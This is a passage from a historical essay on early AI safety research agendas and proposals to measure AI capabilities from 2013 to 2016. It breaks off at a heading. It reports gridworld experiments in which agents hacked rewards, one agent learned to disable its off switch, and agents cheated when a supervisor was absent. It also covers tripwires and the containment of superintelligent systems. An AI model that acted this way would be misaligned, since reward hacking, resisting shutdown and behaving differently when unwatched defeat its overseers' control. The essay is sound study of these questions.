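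One passage may help explain why. The compilers report an argument that the problem of controlling AI changes fundamentally once AI surpasses human level. On this view, researchers should first build deductive arguments that a safety method will work, and only then test it. Like MIRI's argument about testing, this does not rule out measuring what a system can do. But a researcher who accepted it would probably have seen little point in spending a grant on experiments with the programs of 2015.

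### What the grants paid for

FLI announced the winners on 1 July 2015. Tegmark (2015), in *And the winners are…*, reported that 37 teams would receive about $7 million over three years, after a review of almost 300 proposals. FLI later put the amount awarded at $6.5 million. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, had recommended adding $1,186,000 of its own to Musk's money. FLI's *$11M AI safety research program launched* lists 32 research projects, one research centre and four grants for conferences and education.

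Four of the 32 projects were about forecasting AI or modelling its development:

- Katja Grace received $49,310 for AI Impacts, a project that estimated when computers would match the processing power of the brain and looked for sudden jumps in the history of other technologies. The sum comes from Grace (2015), in *New funding for AI Impacts*.
- Seth Baum was to map the routes by which people might build superintelligence. He planned to use fault trees, diagrams that start from a bad outcome and work back to the combinations of events that could cause it. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluation of Safe Development Pathways for Artificial Superintelligence* gives the sum as $100,000.
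- Owen Cotton-Barratt proposed a model for deciding which kinds of safety work deserve money, with estimates of when human-level AI might arrive among its inputs.
- Bart Selman planned to use complexity theory, the study of how much computation a problem requires, to predict how fast AI could advance beyond human level.

The call for proposals in the Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* set project grants at roughly $100,000 to $500,000. Even if Cotton-Barratt and Selman had both received the maximum, the four projects would have received about $1.15 million, or a sixth of the total. None of the four involved giving an AI system a task to see whether it could do something harmful.

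The largest grant, $1.5 million, went to Bostrom for a joint Oxford–Cambridge centre on AI policy. FLI had asked for centres that would forecast how AI would develop under different policies, so some of this money may also have paid for forecasting. In his summary, Bostrom concentrates on having policies ready before superintelligence becomes feasible, and warns that some safety strategies may take decades to put in place.

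Michael Wellman's project on finance came closer to a dangerous-capability evaluation than any of the forecasting work. By 2015 algorithms did most of the trading in many kinds of asset, faster than any person could react. Wellman proposed to simulate markets full of automated traders, search for weaknesses the traders could exploit, and work out how a shock might spread to the wider economy. He wanted to use the results to design market rules and monitoring tools. Wellman identified a harmful ability, and his work had some connection to regulators' decisions. However, he planned to study simulated traders rather than the ones banks were using, and he set no level at which anyone should step in.

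Two other winners planned what would now be called alignment evaluations, which test what a system is inclined to do. Seth Herd wanted to run a simplified model of the brain's motivational system and see whether its goals drifted as it learned. Bas Steunebrink proposed to put a learning machine under pressure to see whether it would keep to its makers' constraints. Benjamin Rubinstein planned software for measuring how easily an attacker could fool a learning system, which treats the AI as the victim of an attack rather than the attacker. Most of the remaining projects dealt with learning human preferences, proving that programs are correct, machine ethics, or law and economics.

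The rules of the competition may have discouraged proposals to measure ability. FLI expected to spend about half the money on computer science, and it limited the programme to research on making AI more robust or beneficial rather than more capable. An applicant who proposed testing AI systems on hacking problems would have had to persuade the reviewers that developers would not simply use the test to build systems that were better at hacking. Some of the 260 or so unsuccessful applicants may have proposed such tests, so the list of winners is better evidence of what the reviewers favoured than of what researchers had thought of. In its 2018 round, FLI funded a project on measuring how general an AI system's abilities are. According to FLI, the investigators' questions included how generality relates to computing resources and to risk, and which combinations of breadth and capability would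 be safe.

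## Concrete Problems in AI Safety, 2016

One of FLI's 2015 grants supported Paul Christiano while he and five colleagues wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. The paper deals more with working systems than any of the other early agendas. It ends its discussion of each problem with experiments that a machine-learning researcher at the time could have begun at once, so a test of dangerous abilities would have fit the format.

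Amodei and colleagues define an accident as unintended and harmful behaviour that emerges from the poor design of a real AI system. Whether harmful behaviour counts as an accident therefore depends on what the designer wanted, even if the designer had only a loose idea of the task. If a robot burgles an office because its owner told it to, the burglary is not an accident, and the paper leaves such cases to a short list of related problems.

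Amodei and colleagues sort accidents by where the design went wrong. The designer may have written down the wrong objective, which leads to negative side effects and reward hacking. The objective may be right but take too many resources to check often, which is the problem of scalable oversight. Or a system with the right objective may still do harm while exploring, or when conditions change after training, because it has learned too little.

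### The five problems and their experiments

The experiment with the block and the vases is about side effects. The obvious measure is the number of vases the agent breaks per attempt. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* proposes moving next to real environments, and finally to new tasks, to see whether the agent's caution carries over.

In the same chapter they discuss penalising an agent for having too much influence, which brings them nearer than anything else in the paper to measuring what an agent could do. The best-known measure of influence is empowerment, which also came up in MIRI's second agenda:

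empowerment = max I(A; S′)

Here A is the agent's future actions, S′ is the resulting state of the world, and I is the number of bits of information that one carries about the other. The maximum is over all the ways the agent might choose its actions. An agent that can only press a button or leave it alone has at most one bit of empowerment, even if the button cuts off the electricity to a million houses. A robot that can switch each of ten desk lamps on or off has ten bits. Amodei and colleagues concluded that empowerment measures how precisely an agent controls its surroundings, and that a penalty would need a better variant. They wanted the variant for training agents and did not suggest using it to compare one year's systems with the next.

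The paper's running example is an office-cleaning robot. If the robot is rewarded for seeing no mess, it might close its eyes, an example of *reward hacking*. The paper recommends experiments with more realistic versions of the "delusion box", a device in a simulated world that lets an agent falsify its own perceptions. In a rich enough physics simulation, for instance, an agent might alter the light around it. The researcher would measure how well the agent did its real task when it could fool itself instead.

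Amodei and colleagues also suggest trip wires. Developers would deliberately leave a few plausible weaknesses in a system's reward function that the agent could exploit but wouldn't if its goals were right. They would watch these weaknesses and stop the agent immediately if it exploited one. This resembles a dangerous-capability evaluation in several ways, since it tests a running system and sets a threshold (one exploit) that triggers a decision. But it tests whether the agent is inclined to exploit a weakness and assumes that it is able to. An agent that left every trip wire alone might still be very good at breaking into computers. Amodei and colleagues also warn that a sufficiently capable agent might see through the trap and do its damage elsewhere.

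For *scalable oversight*, the simplest proposed experiment uses cart-pole, a standard exercise in which a program balances a pole on a moving cart. The researcher shows the program its reward on a random 10% of attempts and compares how quickly it learns with a program that sees its reward every time. Later experiments would use Atari games, where the agent chooses when to see its score, and then tasks where a human provides the rewards. Learning quickly from little feedback is a commercially useful ability, and Amodei and colleagues acknowledge that progress on it would help reinforcement learning in general. They were evidently willing to measure and improve some abilities for the sake of safety.

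A learning agent also has to try actions whose consequences it doesn't know, a few of which it cannot undo. A cleaning robot may experiment with ways of mopping but should not put a wet mop into an electrical socket. For *safe exploration*, the paper proposes a suite of toy worlds containing disasters that a careful agent could foresee. Agents would be scored on how often they ran into these disasters while learning, or on how severe the disasters were. The eventual aim was a single design that could learn to avoid the disasters in every world.

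In the last experiment, on *distributional shift*, a researcher trains a speech recognition system on a standard set of recordings and then tests it on noisy or accented speech. The researcher measures calibration, the match between the system's confidence and its accuracy. Words given 80% confidence should be right about 80% of the time. Amodei and colleagues would have accepted poor transcripts from a system that reported low confidence in them. A system that got half the words wrong could earn a perfect calibration score by reporting 50% confidence throughout, while a far more accurate but slightly overconfident one would score worse.

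### A cleaning robot with two scores

The following example uses the paper's cleaning robot and invented numbers to show how much these quantities differ from a measure of danger.

An office manager tests two robots, A and B, by having each clean 200 rooms. Each breaks 10 objects, so both have a breakage score of 10 ÷ 200 = 0.05 objects per room. The manager then asks each robot to attempt 40 other jobs, from folding towels to opening a locked filing cabinet. Robot A completes 3, while Robot B completes 31, including opening the cabinet and ordering chemicals through the office's account.

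The breakage score could not have revealed this difference, because it measures only what a robot does while cleaning. Robot B had no reason to open the cabinet during those 200 rooms, so its score would have been 0.05 whether it could do three other jobs or all forty. To find out which, someone had to ask it to open the cabinet, because cleaning another 200 rooms and counting more carefully would not have shown the answer.

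Suppose the manufacturer now gives robot B a better camera and better planning software. It breaks two objects in the next 200 rooms, so its breakage score falls to 0.01, and it can do 36 of the forty jobs. A manager who sees only the breakages will conclude that the robot has become five times safer. The two scores may well be related, since a robot that sees and plans better should also bump into fewer things. But then breakages would be a misleading warning sign, because the more capable robot would look less dangerous.

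Most of the forty jobs are harmless, so counting them doesn't measure danger either. An evaluator would pick out the jobs involving the cabinet and the chemicals, test the robot on harder versions of both, and decide beforehand what result would keep it off the market.

### Accidents without extreme scenarios

Most public discussion of AI accidents before 2016 was about superintelligent machines with badly chosen goals. Amodei and colleagues thought that invoking such scenarios led to imprecise speculation, and that accidents could be discussed productively without them. Olah (2016), in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, described the paper's five problems as "minor issues today" that would matter more in future systems.

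Amodei and his co-authors had good reason to write for a sceptical audience. Conn (2016), in *Transcript*, recalls watching four White House symposia that summer at which researchers repeatedly insisted on talking only about short-term issues. Andrew Ng, then at Baidu, had compared worrying about the long term to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. In the interview that Conn published, Amodei told Seth Baum that he found the work of Bostrom and Yudkowsky thought-provoking, but he wanted researchers to focus for the time being on systems that people were building or would build within a few years. He put great weight on an "empirical feedback loop", in which a researcher suspects a fault, tests for it, and tries again.

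The approach won over at least one prominent critic. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, had complained that talk of AI's dangers was too vague for scientists to engage with. He told MIT Technology Review that these were "the right people asking the right questions", though he added that time would tell about the answers. Two months after publication, Amodei, a co-author, said that machine-learning researchers had responded better than he expected, and that people had told him they wanted to work on the problems. Those most worried about the long term were also pleased, and MIRI called the agenda very promising. Krakovna (2016), in *New AI Safety Research Agenda From Google Brain*, called it a milestone, and the following year she helped turn some of its problems into a set of tests.

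The same approach made it unnecessary to ask when a system becomes dangerous. Amodei told Baum that Bostrom's scenarios are what happens when the five problems occur in a system more powerful than people. On this view, a robot that breaks a vase and a superintelligence that wrecks a city have the same fault. A researcher can study the fault in the robot without knowing when superintelligence will arrive, and a good solution will be useful whenever it does. Jeff Kaufman's notes, *Conversation with Dario Amodei* (2017), record the related view that the most valuable safety research also helps to solve present problems and can proceed like any other machine-learning research.

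Still, several passages implicitly raise the question of how capable a system must be before it is dangerous. Amodei and colleagues suspect that reward hacking becomes dangerous only in fairly advanced agents. If so, one could try to find out how advanced an agent must be before reward hacking turns from a nuisance into a threat. They also write in their conclusion that the risk of larger accidents is harder to gauge than the risk of small ones. In response, they looked for methods that would stay relevant as systems grew more powerful, but did not propose a way to measure the risk.

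In the interview, Amodei said that AI was nowhere near matching the range of things people can do. This was surely right in 2016. He was judging the robot's second score, the number of jobs it can do, from general knowledge of the field. His feedback loop would have worked just as well for tracking that score from year to year.

### AI Safety Gridworlds

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), from DeepMind, presents nine toy worlds of the kind the agenda had called for. In each, an agent moves up, down, left or right on a grid of at most ten cells by ten. The agent observes a reward function R but not a performance function R*, which expresses what the designers want, including safe behaviour. Leike and colleagues call a problem one of specification if R and R* differ, and one of robustness if they are the same and the difficulty is only in earning the reward.

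In the world for side effects, a box blocks the agent's way to a goal. The agent earns 50 points for reaching the goal and loses one for every step. If it pushes the box straight down, the box ends up in a corner and the agent can never get it out again, which costs ten points on R* and nothing on R. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), which reuses this world, gives the totals:

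| Route | R (visible) | R* (hidden) |
|---|---|---|
| Push the box into the corner | 45 | 35 |
| Take two more steps and push it sideways | 43 | 43 |

A learner that cares only about visible reward will take the upper route for the sake of two points.

Leike and colleagues trained two well-known learning programs, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps in each world. Both pushed the box into the corner. In a boat race that paid three points for each arrow crossed in the right direction, both went back and forth over one arrow instead of completing the course. When their job was to water tomatoes, each put a bucket over its head, which made every plant look watered. A2C, but not Rainbow, learned to press a button that disabled its off switch.

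In one of the worlds, which tests for a more worrying kind of behaviour, an agent can take a short cut across a forbidden tile and loses 30 points for it only if a supervisor is present. Both programs learned to cheat when the supervisor was away. Leike and colleagues compare this to the diesel cars that ran cleanly only when they detected an emissions test. Today's evaluators also want to know whether a model can tell when someone is testing it. The gridworld does not test that, because the designers tell the agent at every step whether the supervisor is there. As with the button, the bucket and the trip wires of 2016, the experimenter gives the agent a way to misbehave and watches whether the agent uses it.

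In the robustness worlds, the score measures only competence. In one, a lake of lava shifts by a single row after training, and the two programs did badly, averaging −72.5 and −78.5 points. Leike and colleagues reasoned that any learner has an incentive to get better at such problems, because doing so earns more reward, whereas a faulty reward function gives it no incentive to correct the fault. They therefore gave priority to the specification problems. This is a sensible way to divide up research on design, but if competence will grow without anyone's help, somebody also needs to track how competent the systems are.

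Leike, Krakovna and Orseau called for a test suite to "constantly monitor the safety of our agents". In *Specifying AI safety problems in simple environments* (2017), they credit *Concrete Problems* with the shift towards empirical testing and describe their grid worlds as a way to measure "safe behaviours". Their approach had real programs, regular measurement and a published score, but it measured no dangerous ability, since skill at crossing a ten-by-ten grid could not hurt anyone. They also tied no result to a decision about a system.

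Later benchmarks kept this design. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes OpenAI's Safety Gym, where simulated robots head for a goal and incur costs for entering unsafe areas. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) tests language models in the gridworlds without telling them anything about the objective, and again reports R and R* separately. These scores do not measure the many things a language model can do besides move around a grid.

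### Raji and Dobbe's criticism

Raji and Dobbe (2024), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, object to the agenda on different grounds. For three of the five problems, they find a real failure that seems to fit and argue that the technical description misses most of what went wrong.

They use two car crashes as examples for safe exploration. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, after its software failed to identify a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk. The safety driver had been looking at a phone. Uber's managers could check on drivers afterwards but rarely did, and federal investigators faulted the company's "inadequate safety culture". In 2016 a Tesla on autopilot in Florida failed to tell the white side of a truck from the sky. The driver could have overridden the system at any moment but did nothing, and the investigators named overreliance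 on automation among the causes. In both cases a safety mechanism existed and worked, but people did not use it.

Their example of a side effect is the Netflix Prize, a contest to improve the company's film recommendations, which led to a lawsuit over the exposure of subscribers' viewing records. Their example for scalable oversight is a version of IBM's Watson on which a Houston cancer centre spent $62 million over five years. Because privacy law prevented the use of patient records, the system learned from guidelines and journal articles. When a new drug transformed the treatment of some lung cancers after results from 55 patients, four of whom had lung cancer, Watson could not adjust its advice based on so few cases.

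Raji and Dobbe conclude that safety research should study errors in ordinary engineering, check its problems against real cases, and consider everyone a system affects instead of only its designer's intentions. Dobbe (2025) repeats the complaint in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, a response to the International AI Safety Report.

The best reply is that the agenda openly covers only part of the subject. Amodei and colleagues expressly support work on privacy, fairness and policy, and they write that methods against side effects cannot replace extensive testing or careful thought about each system's failures. Amodei told Baum that research is "a process of specialization". The technical work was also badly needed in Raji and Dobbe's own examples. A better safety culture might have kept the Uber driver watching the road, but a car that could handle distributional shift, by recognising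 that it was seeing something unfamiliar, might have braked by itself. Later work also includes some of what Raji and Dobbe wanted. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) lists the hazards of deployment as a research area, and *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues that work on bias, misinformation and privacy is continuous with the topics the field has treated as central.

The reply is weaker on the definition of an accident. Netflix chose to release the records, so the harm came from a decision and not from a system that departed from its designer's wishes. A program that breaks into computers for a criminal falls outside the definition for the same reason. Raji and Dobbe did not ask for tests of dangerous abilities, and such tests would not have helped in Tempe, where the car could do too little. Their demand for real cases would also have counted against such tests in 2016, when there were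 hardly any cases to study. But researchers who had stopped using the designer's intention as their standard would have had less reason to overlook what a system could do for someone who meant harm.

Specialisation works only if somebody takes on the problems that specialists leave out. In its list of related problems, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" cites six works on fairness, six on attacks against AI systems, and only one on the use of AI to attack or harm people. That one is an open letter about autonomous weapons.

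## Proposals of the time that came close

Outside the four early agendas, proposals to monitor AI systems or their progress came from a philosopher, several forecasters, a new AI company and the US government between 2013 and 2016. Most were designed to find out something other than whether a system was dangerous, so they fail different parts of the four-part test.

### Tripwires

According to an essay published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, Bostrom distinguishes two ways of controlling a machine much more intelligent than people. Motivation selection means giving the machine goals that are in people's interest, and capability control means limiting what it can do. Developers might box the machine in, reduce its internal abilities, or give it strong reasons to behave. They might also install tripwires, which Bostrom defines in *Superintelligence* as mechanisms to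 "automatically detect and react to various kinds of containment failure or attempted transgression".

One proposal was to keep a machine in a room without an internet connection and give it a network socket that led nowhere. If the machine ever sent a signal through the socket, a switch would cut its power. No other proposal of the period linked a result to a decision so firmly, because the machine would be off before anyone could argue that the alarm was a mistake. The developer would still have to decide what to do next, and a team in a hurry might change a few lines of code and switch the machine back on.

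Like the trip wires in *Concrete Problems*, the socket would not detect a machine that could get out but was not inclined to. FLI's survey for grant applicants describes a tripwire that responds to ability instead. Operators would test the machine at short intervals and shut it down if its score passed a limit.

They could also watch how fast the score was rising. Say the limit is 100, and the machine scores 40 on Monday, 44 on Tuesday and 66 on Wednesday. An alarm set to detect any daily rise above 20% would go off on Wednesday, when the score rises by 50%, but an alarm set to the limit would not have gone off yet. At that pace, the score would reach 99 on Thursday and be far past the limit on Friday.

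Bostrom gave tripwires a limited role because he doubted that a trap designed by people would hold a machine much cleverer than them. He thought any method of control had to be in place before the machine became superintelligent, since afterwards it might have a decisive advantage over everyone. *Superintelligence 13*, a set of notes for an online group reading Bostrom's book, adds that boxing, stunting and tripwires seem only to stall a superintelligence, and that somebody less careful may meanwhile build one without restraints. The notes compare capability control to slowing AI research, which helps while people look for a better solution.

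Tripwires can fairly be described as a way to gain time, but that is a less serious criticism than it sounds. Developers who now promise to halt at a capability threshold also do so to gain time, so that they can finish the safeguards. The greater weakness, for someone who wanted to measure danger in 2014, is that tripwires, like the alarm in FLI's survey, would have produced no readings from the systems of the day.

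### How fast algorithms improve

Forecasters collected data on the performance of existing systems. In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, Grace (2013) gathered records of how quickly programs had improved at well-defined problems, including competition results, published ratings and developers' own tests. She worked on the report as a visiting fellow at MIRI, which announced that its purpose was to shed light on the "microeconomics" of an intelligence explosion. If software minds one day improve as fast as their algorithms can, past algorithmic progress might indicate how fast that would be.

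She took the total improvement in an area, estimated how much came from faster computers, and attributed the rest to better algorithms.

| Area | Improvement |
|---|---|
| Boolean satisfiability (finding values that make a logical formula true) | 5–15% a year in recent competitions |
| Chess | About 50 Elo points a year for four decades |
| Go | About one stone a year for three decades |
| Factoring | 5.5 more digits a year for two decades |
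| Physics simulation | Large gains, roughly half of them from hardware |
| Mixed integer programming (a kind of optimization used in planning) | Some algorithms doubled in speed each year |
| Machine learning | Steeply diminishing gains in percentage accuracy |

Chess and Go count as one area, game playing, in her total of six.

Elo ratings predict results between players. If one player is rated *d* points above another, the stronger player's expected share of the points is

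E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

With *d* = 50, E is about 0.57, so a typical leading chess program would have scored about 57% against the leading program of the year before. It would have scored about 95% against the leader of ten years earlier, where *d* = 500. Someone who watched only a few games a year would hardly have noticed the annual change.

Grace's main result was that gains from better algorithms had been 50 to 100 percent as large as gains from better hardware. Algorithms also tended to improve in small steps, and fairly smoothly over the years. She reasoned that if algorithms reliably become twice as good every six months to five years, an intelligence explosion might take about that long. But she warned that the pace could change once machines did the research.

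Factoring has the most obvious criminal use of the abilities in the table. Factoring a number means finding the primes that multiply to give it, and much of the encryption in use in 2013 was safe only because nobody could factor numbers of several hundred digits. If a bank's encryption relied on a number 110 digits longer than the longest anyone had factored, the record would reach it in 20 years at 5.5 digits a year, and the bank could plan to change its system well before then. This example has nearly everything the four-part test requires: a harmful ability, a measured record, a known level and a decision. But Grace was asking a different question, and mathematicians wrote the programs that set these records. Those programs had little to do with AI.

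She cautioned that developers pursue goals other than speed and accuracy, and that qualities that are easy to measure may improve faster than the ones people care about. A field can also appear to speed up or slow down depending on the scale. On a chart of percentages, a translation program's improvement from 90% to 91% accuracy looks the same as one from 30% to 31%, but the first eliminates a tenth of the remaining errors and the second only a seventieth.

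Measured by percentage accuracy, machine learning appeared to have shrinking returns, although Grace noted that progress on some vision tasks had recently sped up. AI Impacts later republished her findings and warned that nobody had updated them since 2013, and that machine learning in particular had generally seen more progress by 2017. Someone who extrapolated her percentages would have expected a slowdown in the field that later produced general-purpose models.

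Grace continued this work at AI Impacts, where much of the research was on discontinuities, or sudden jumps in a technology. The method is to draw the past trend and count how many years of ordinary progress a jump equals. If a record had risen by ten units a year and then rose by 300 in one year, the jump would equal thirty years of progress. One of the project's early cases was the atomic bomb, which released far more energy per kilogram than any earlier explosive.

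AI Impacts' research on discontinuities in technological progress mattered to anyone hoping for advance warning, because steady progress in the past offers little reassurance if sudden jumps are common. But the project studied the history of technology and didn't test AI systems for the abilities that might make a jump dangerous. *Forecasting AI Progress: A Research Agenda* (2020) describes the project's work on discontinuities as extensive but reports few attempts to model progress in AI itself.

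### From tasks to abilities

One of those few was *Modeling Progress in AI* (2015), by Miles Brundage, then at Arizona State University. Brundage complained that people made confident claims about the pace of AI without stating their assumptions. Benchmarks recorded how good a program was at one task at one time. Surveys were mostly about when AI would reach human level, although machines were already far better than people at some things and far worse at others.

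Brundage wanted a model that related these scattered measurements to each other and to their causes. He based its structure partly on the work of José Hernández-Orallo, a computer scientist who in 2014 had reviewed the many ways of evaluating AI. Hernández-Orallo distinguished tests of a task, such as labeling a particular set of images, from tests of an ability, such as vision or perception, though he noted that there is no sharp line between the two. He also compared the subfields of AI to the factors psychologists divide human intelligence into, such as reading or visual processing. Brundage used these ideas to build a hierarchy with general intelligence at the top, abilities in the middle and tasks at the bottom.

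The same distinction explains why a good score on a set of hacking problems may not predict success in real attacks.

Several of Brundage's other ideas would now be familiar to anyone who tests models for danger:

- He preferred to speak of "states of the art" in the plural, because the same algorithm performs differently on an ordinary computer and on the world's largest cluster. Evaluators today have to specify the computing power and tools behind a score for the same reason.
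- He thought a given level of performance represented more progress if a non-expert could get it out of the system than if it took a graduate student. Whether a novice can get expert results is now one of the main questions about misuse.
- He warned that separate abilities do not add up automatically. If one program understands language and another recognises objects, no single program can yet do a job that needs both.

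Brundage's paper contains a design for a model but no forecast. Hardware speed would be a separate variable, because faster hardware improves existing algorithms, makes larger ones practical, and lets researchers run more experiments. The number and quality of researchers would be another variable. He left estimating the sizes of these effects to later work. He also drew some modest lessons from earlier studies of forecasting, including that short-term and quantitative forecasts tend to do better than long-term and qualitative ones.

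He wanted to use his model of present progress to study unemployment. He considered the literature on AI risk, including Bostrom's formulas for how quickly a machine's intelligence might grow, but found it less useful for this purpose because it often began with a machine that already had human-level abilities in some areas. Because he was interested in jobs, and the people interested in catastrophe tended to start with abilities that present systems lacked, neither had much reason to ask how far a 2015 program was from doing serious harm.

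The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, later built a public record of the kind Brundage's model would have needed. Its *Measuring the Progress of AI Research* listed problems, one or more metrics for each, and the scores teams had reached. Contributors could label a problem as solvable by most capable people, by only the very best people or organisations, or by nobody. These labels ranked problems by difficulty, so a very hard game and a very hard cyberattack could have had the same label.

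### OpenAI's living metric

Six months after its founding, OpenAI proposed to measure its own systems. *OpenAI technical goals* (OpenAI, 2016) listed measurement first, ahead of a household robot, an agent that understands language, and a single agent that can play many games. OpenAI acknowledged that a metric for intelligence is hard to define but thought it needed one to focus its research. It planned a "living metric" of how well an agent achieves its user's intended goal in a wide range of environments.

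The environments were to include games, robotics and language tasks, all using the same kinds of actions and observations so that one agent could attempt everything. A company that said its mission was safe AI was planning to test real systems repeatedly, but the results would have been a weak measure of danger. Suppose the metric is the average score over 100 environments, each scored from 0 to 1, and one environment requires the agent to break into a server. An agent that goes from complete failure to complete success at the break-in raises its average by only 0.01. It could gain as much by improving its score by 0.1 on each of ten video games.

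The measure also depends on the user's intended goal, so an agent may score badly either because it cannot do what the user wants or because it can but does something else. A safety researcher would want to separate these cases, since the first agent is weak and the second may be both capable and disobedient.

On 5 December 2016, OpenAI followed up by releasing *Universe*, software "for measuring and training an AI's general intelligence". An agent in Universe received the pixels on a screen as input and operated a virtual keyboard and mouse, as a person would. The first release had about a thousand environments, most of them simple browser games, but only about a hundred had a score an agent could learn from. A set of 80 small web tasks ranged from clicking a button to answering a message in a mock email program.

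The early results show how narrow a superhuman score could be. After an hour of training, OpenAI's starter agent reached +17 at Pong, where 21 is a perfect score. People playing the same version scored −11 because the game ran too fast for them. OpenAI's researchers wrote that an agent could not carry its experience from one task to the next, and they promised a benchmark for such transfer.

OpenAI's Universe could run almost any program, including a command-line terminal, so a researcher could have used it for hacking tests. The agents of 2016 would surely have failed them all. OpenAI wanted tasks that would help build more general agents, and tests that every agent failed would have taught its researchers little about how to build them.

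OpenAI later posted a notice with Universe's code marking it as superseded by Retro, a library for research on older video games. In OpenAI's *Retro Contest*, held from April to June 2018, entrants' algorithms had about 18 hours of play on each previously unseen level. The baseline algorithms still did far worse than people who had played for one hour. *Gym Retro* (2018) then extended the collection to more than 1,000 games, for studying whether skill at one game carries over to similar ones.

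OpenAI developed the web tasks into a 2017 paper, *World of Bits*. Casey Chu, who worked on the company's ChatGPT agent, later told an interviewer that the team's codename for the agent's computer-use part was "World of Bits 2". The Decoder, which reported the remark, traced the work back to Universe. Environments built partly for measurement were thus an early step toward a product that operates a computer for its user. Measurement also remained one of OpenAI's public aims. Testifying to Congress for the company, Clark (2018) recommended, among other things, measuring AI's progress and capabilities.

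### Detecting a secret breakthrough

Five weeks after the post on technical goals, OpenAI published a second list, of projects it wanted to hire experts to lead. The first problem Sutskever, Amodei and Altman (2016) listed in *Special projects* was detecting whether someone is secretly using a breakthrough AI system. They reasoned that as more organisations and money went into AI research, it became more likely that one of them would make an advance, keep it secret and perhaps use it maliciously. They suggested looking for signs in the news, financial markets and online games.

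This is the only proposal here that starts from the possibility of someone deliberately misusing a powerful system. Amodei had just published *Concrete Problems*, which sets misuse aside, so he was evidently thinking about both accidents and misuse that summer. Unlike in an ordinary evaluation, the investigators would not have access to the system. They would have to infer its existence from what it did, much as a casino infers card counting from a run of wins.

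The inference is difficult because rare things are hard to find even with a good test. Suppose that ten million people trade on a market and one account belongs to a secret AI. A detector that always recognises the AI, and wrongly flags only one human trader in 10,000, will still produce about 1,000 false alarms. Investigators could narrow these down by combining evidence from several places, but an AI that traded modestly might never be flagged. The three executives did not describe a detector, name a level of performance that would count as a breakthrough, or say what OpenAI should do if it found a secret AI. Even a successful detector would have found the system only after it was in use.

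Two other projects on OpenAI's list also come close to modern evaluations. One was to build an agent that wins online programming competitions, because a program that can write programs would obviously be very powerful. The other was to develop defences against hackers who use AI, on the expectation that "an early use of AI will be to break into computer systems". Programming contests produce scores that can be compared from year to year, and writing code is a large part of breaking into computers, so a chart of AI's contest results would have been a reasonable early indicator of its cyber ability. But OpenAI did not propose using contest results to estimate how close AI was to carrying out cyberattacks.

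### The White House's milestones

In *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (October 2016), the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across the US government, noted that most basic AI research was still public. It also warned that if competition made companies more secretive, monitoring progress might become harder and public concern might grow.

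The council wanted milestones that could represent or foreshadow large leaps in ability, especially any that indicated general AI was approaching. When its staff asked researchers for suggestions, the answers fell into three groups:

1. A single system succeeds at broader and less structured tasks. A housecleaning robot as capable as a person at the full range of routine cleaning would be such a milestone.
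2. One method takes over a set of applications that previously needed several different methods.
3. Researchers solve a specific technical problem. The most common suggestion was transfer learning, where a system applies what it has learned in one task to another. For example, a program trained to translate English into Spanish might quickly learn to translate Chinese into French, or to write poetry in Russian.

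None of these milestones is dangerous in itself, but they would have been a reasonable place to start. Language models now translate between many pairs of languages and write Russian verse on request. A model with such broad skills is also the most likely to have latent abilities, so an official who saw AI reach the second or third milestone would have had good reason to order tests for harmful ones. The report did not suggest such tests, and it did not say how anyone would establish that AI had reached a milestone, beyond relying on experts and updating the list as their consensus changed.

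It was much more definite about who should watch, and assigned the task to a subcommittee on machine learning and AI, set up that May, with members from twenty departments and agencies, including the Department of Defense, the CIA and the National Security Agency. The subcommittee was to report regularly to senior administration officials and consider reporting to the public. The government as a whole was to monitor progress in other countries, and companies were to keep it informed about their own progress, including whether they expected to reach a milestone soon. A government that followed this advice would have had a way to receive warnings years before developers began sharing the results of dangerous-capability evaluations.

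The council was less clear about what officials should do with a warning. Its stated aim was early notice of changes abroad that might require changes in US policy. But it agreed with the experts who thought general AI was at least decades away, and concluded that long-term fears about superintelligence should have "little impact on current policy". It argued that the right policies in the near and medium term were almost the same whether or not those fears were justified. On that view, reaching a milestone would not have called for any particular response.

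The argument had some merit in 2016, because work on security, privacy and ordinary safety would be useful however AI developed. It is a weaker reason for not deciding how to respond if general AI arrives early. Such a plan takes little effort to write, and the council itself reported that the pace of progress since 2010 had surprised AI researchers. The best error rate in a popular image-recognition contest had fallen from 26% to 3.5% in four years, below the 5% rate for people.

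### Benchmarks in the federal research plan

*The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2016), published by the National Science and Technology Council, sets out the research that the US government should fund. One of its seven strategies is to measure AI through standards, benchmarks and testbeds. It calls for standard ways to quantify properties including accuracy, risk, explainability, bias, economic impact and performance compared with people.

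The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US federal laboratory, had already been running or supporting tests of face-recognition software since 1993. In some of these tests, the testers withheld the data from the companies whose products they were testing, so that nobody could tune a program to the answers. NIST also had standard tests for emergency robots, and buyers could use the results to choose between models. With this experience, it could in principle also have tested programs for skill at cyberattacks.

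In the plan's section on long-term safety, the council considers systems that rewrite their own software and asks for research on "confinement strategies for preventing the release of systems while they are being evaluated". Developers now follow this sequence, testing a system before deciding whether to release it. The council does not specify what evaluators should test for or what result should keep a system confined. It cites both *Concrete Problems* and the FLI priorities, but neither contains an answer to these questions.

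The plan also mentions the Cyber Grand Challenge, a contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, in which programs analysed and countered cyberattacks without human help. At the final in August 2016, less than two months after the release of *Concrete Problems*, the programs earned points partly by proving that they could exploit flaws in their rivals' software. The contest thus publicly tested real systems for an ability that could cause serious harm. But DARPA ran it to advance automated defence, and set no score at which such programs would become too dangerous to release. The council cited the contest only as an example of research on AI in cybersecurity.

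In June 2019 the next administration updated the plan in the National Science and Technology Council's *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2019). President Trump had already made AI a matter of national leadership in an executive order.

### How the proposals score

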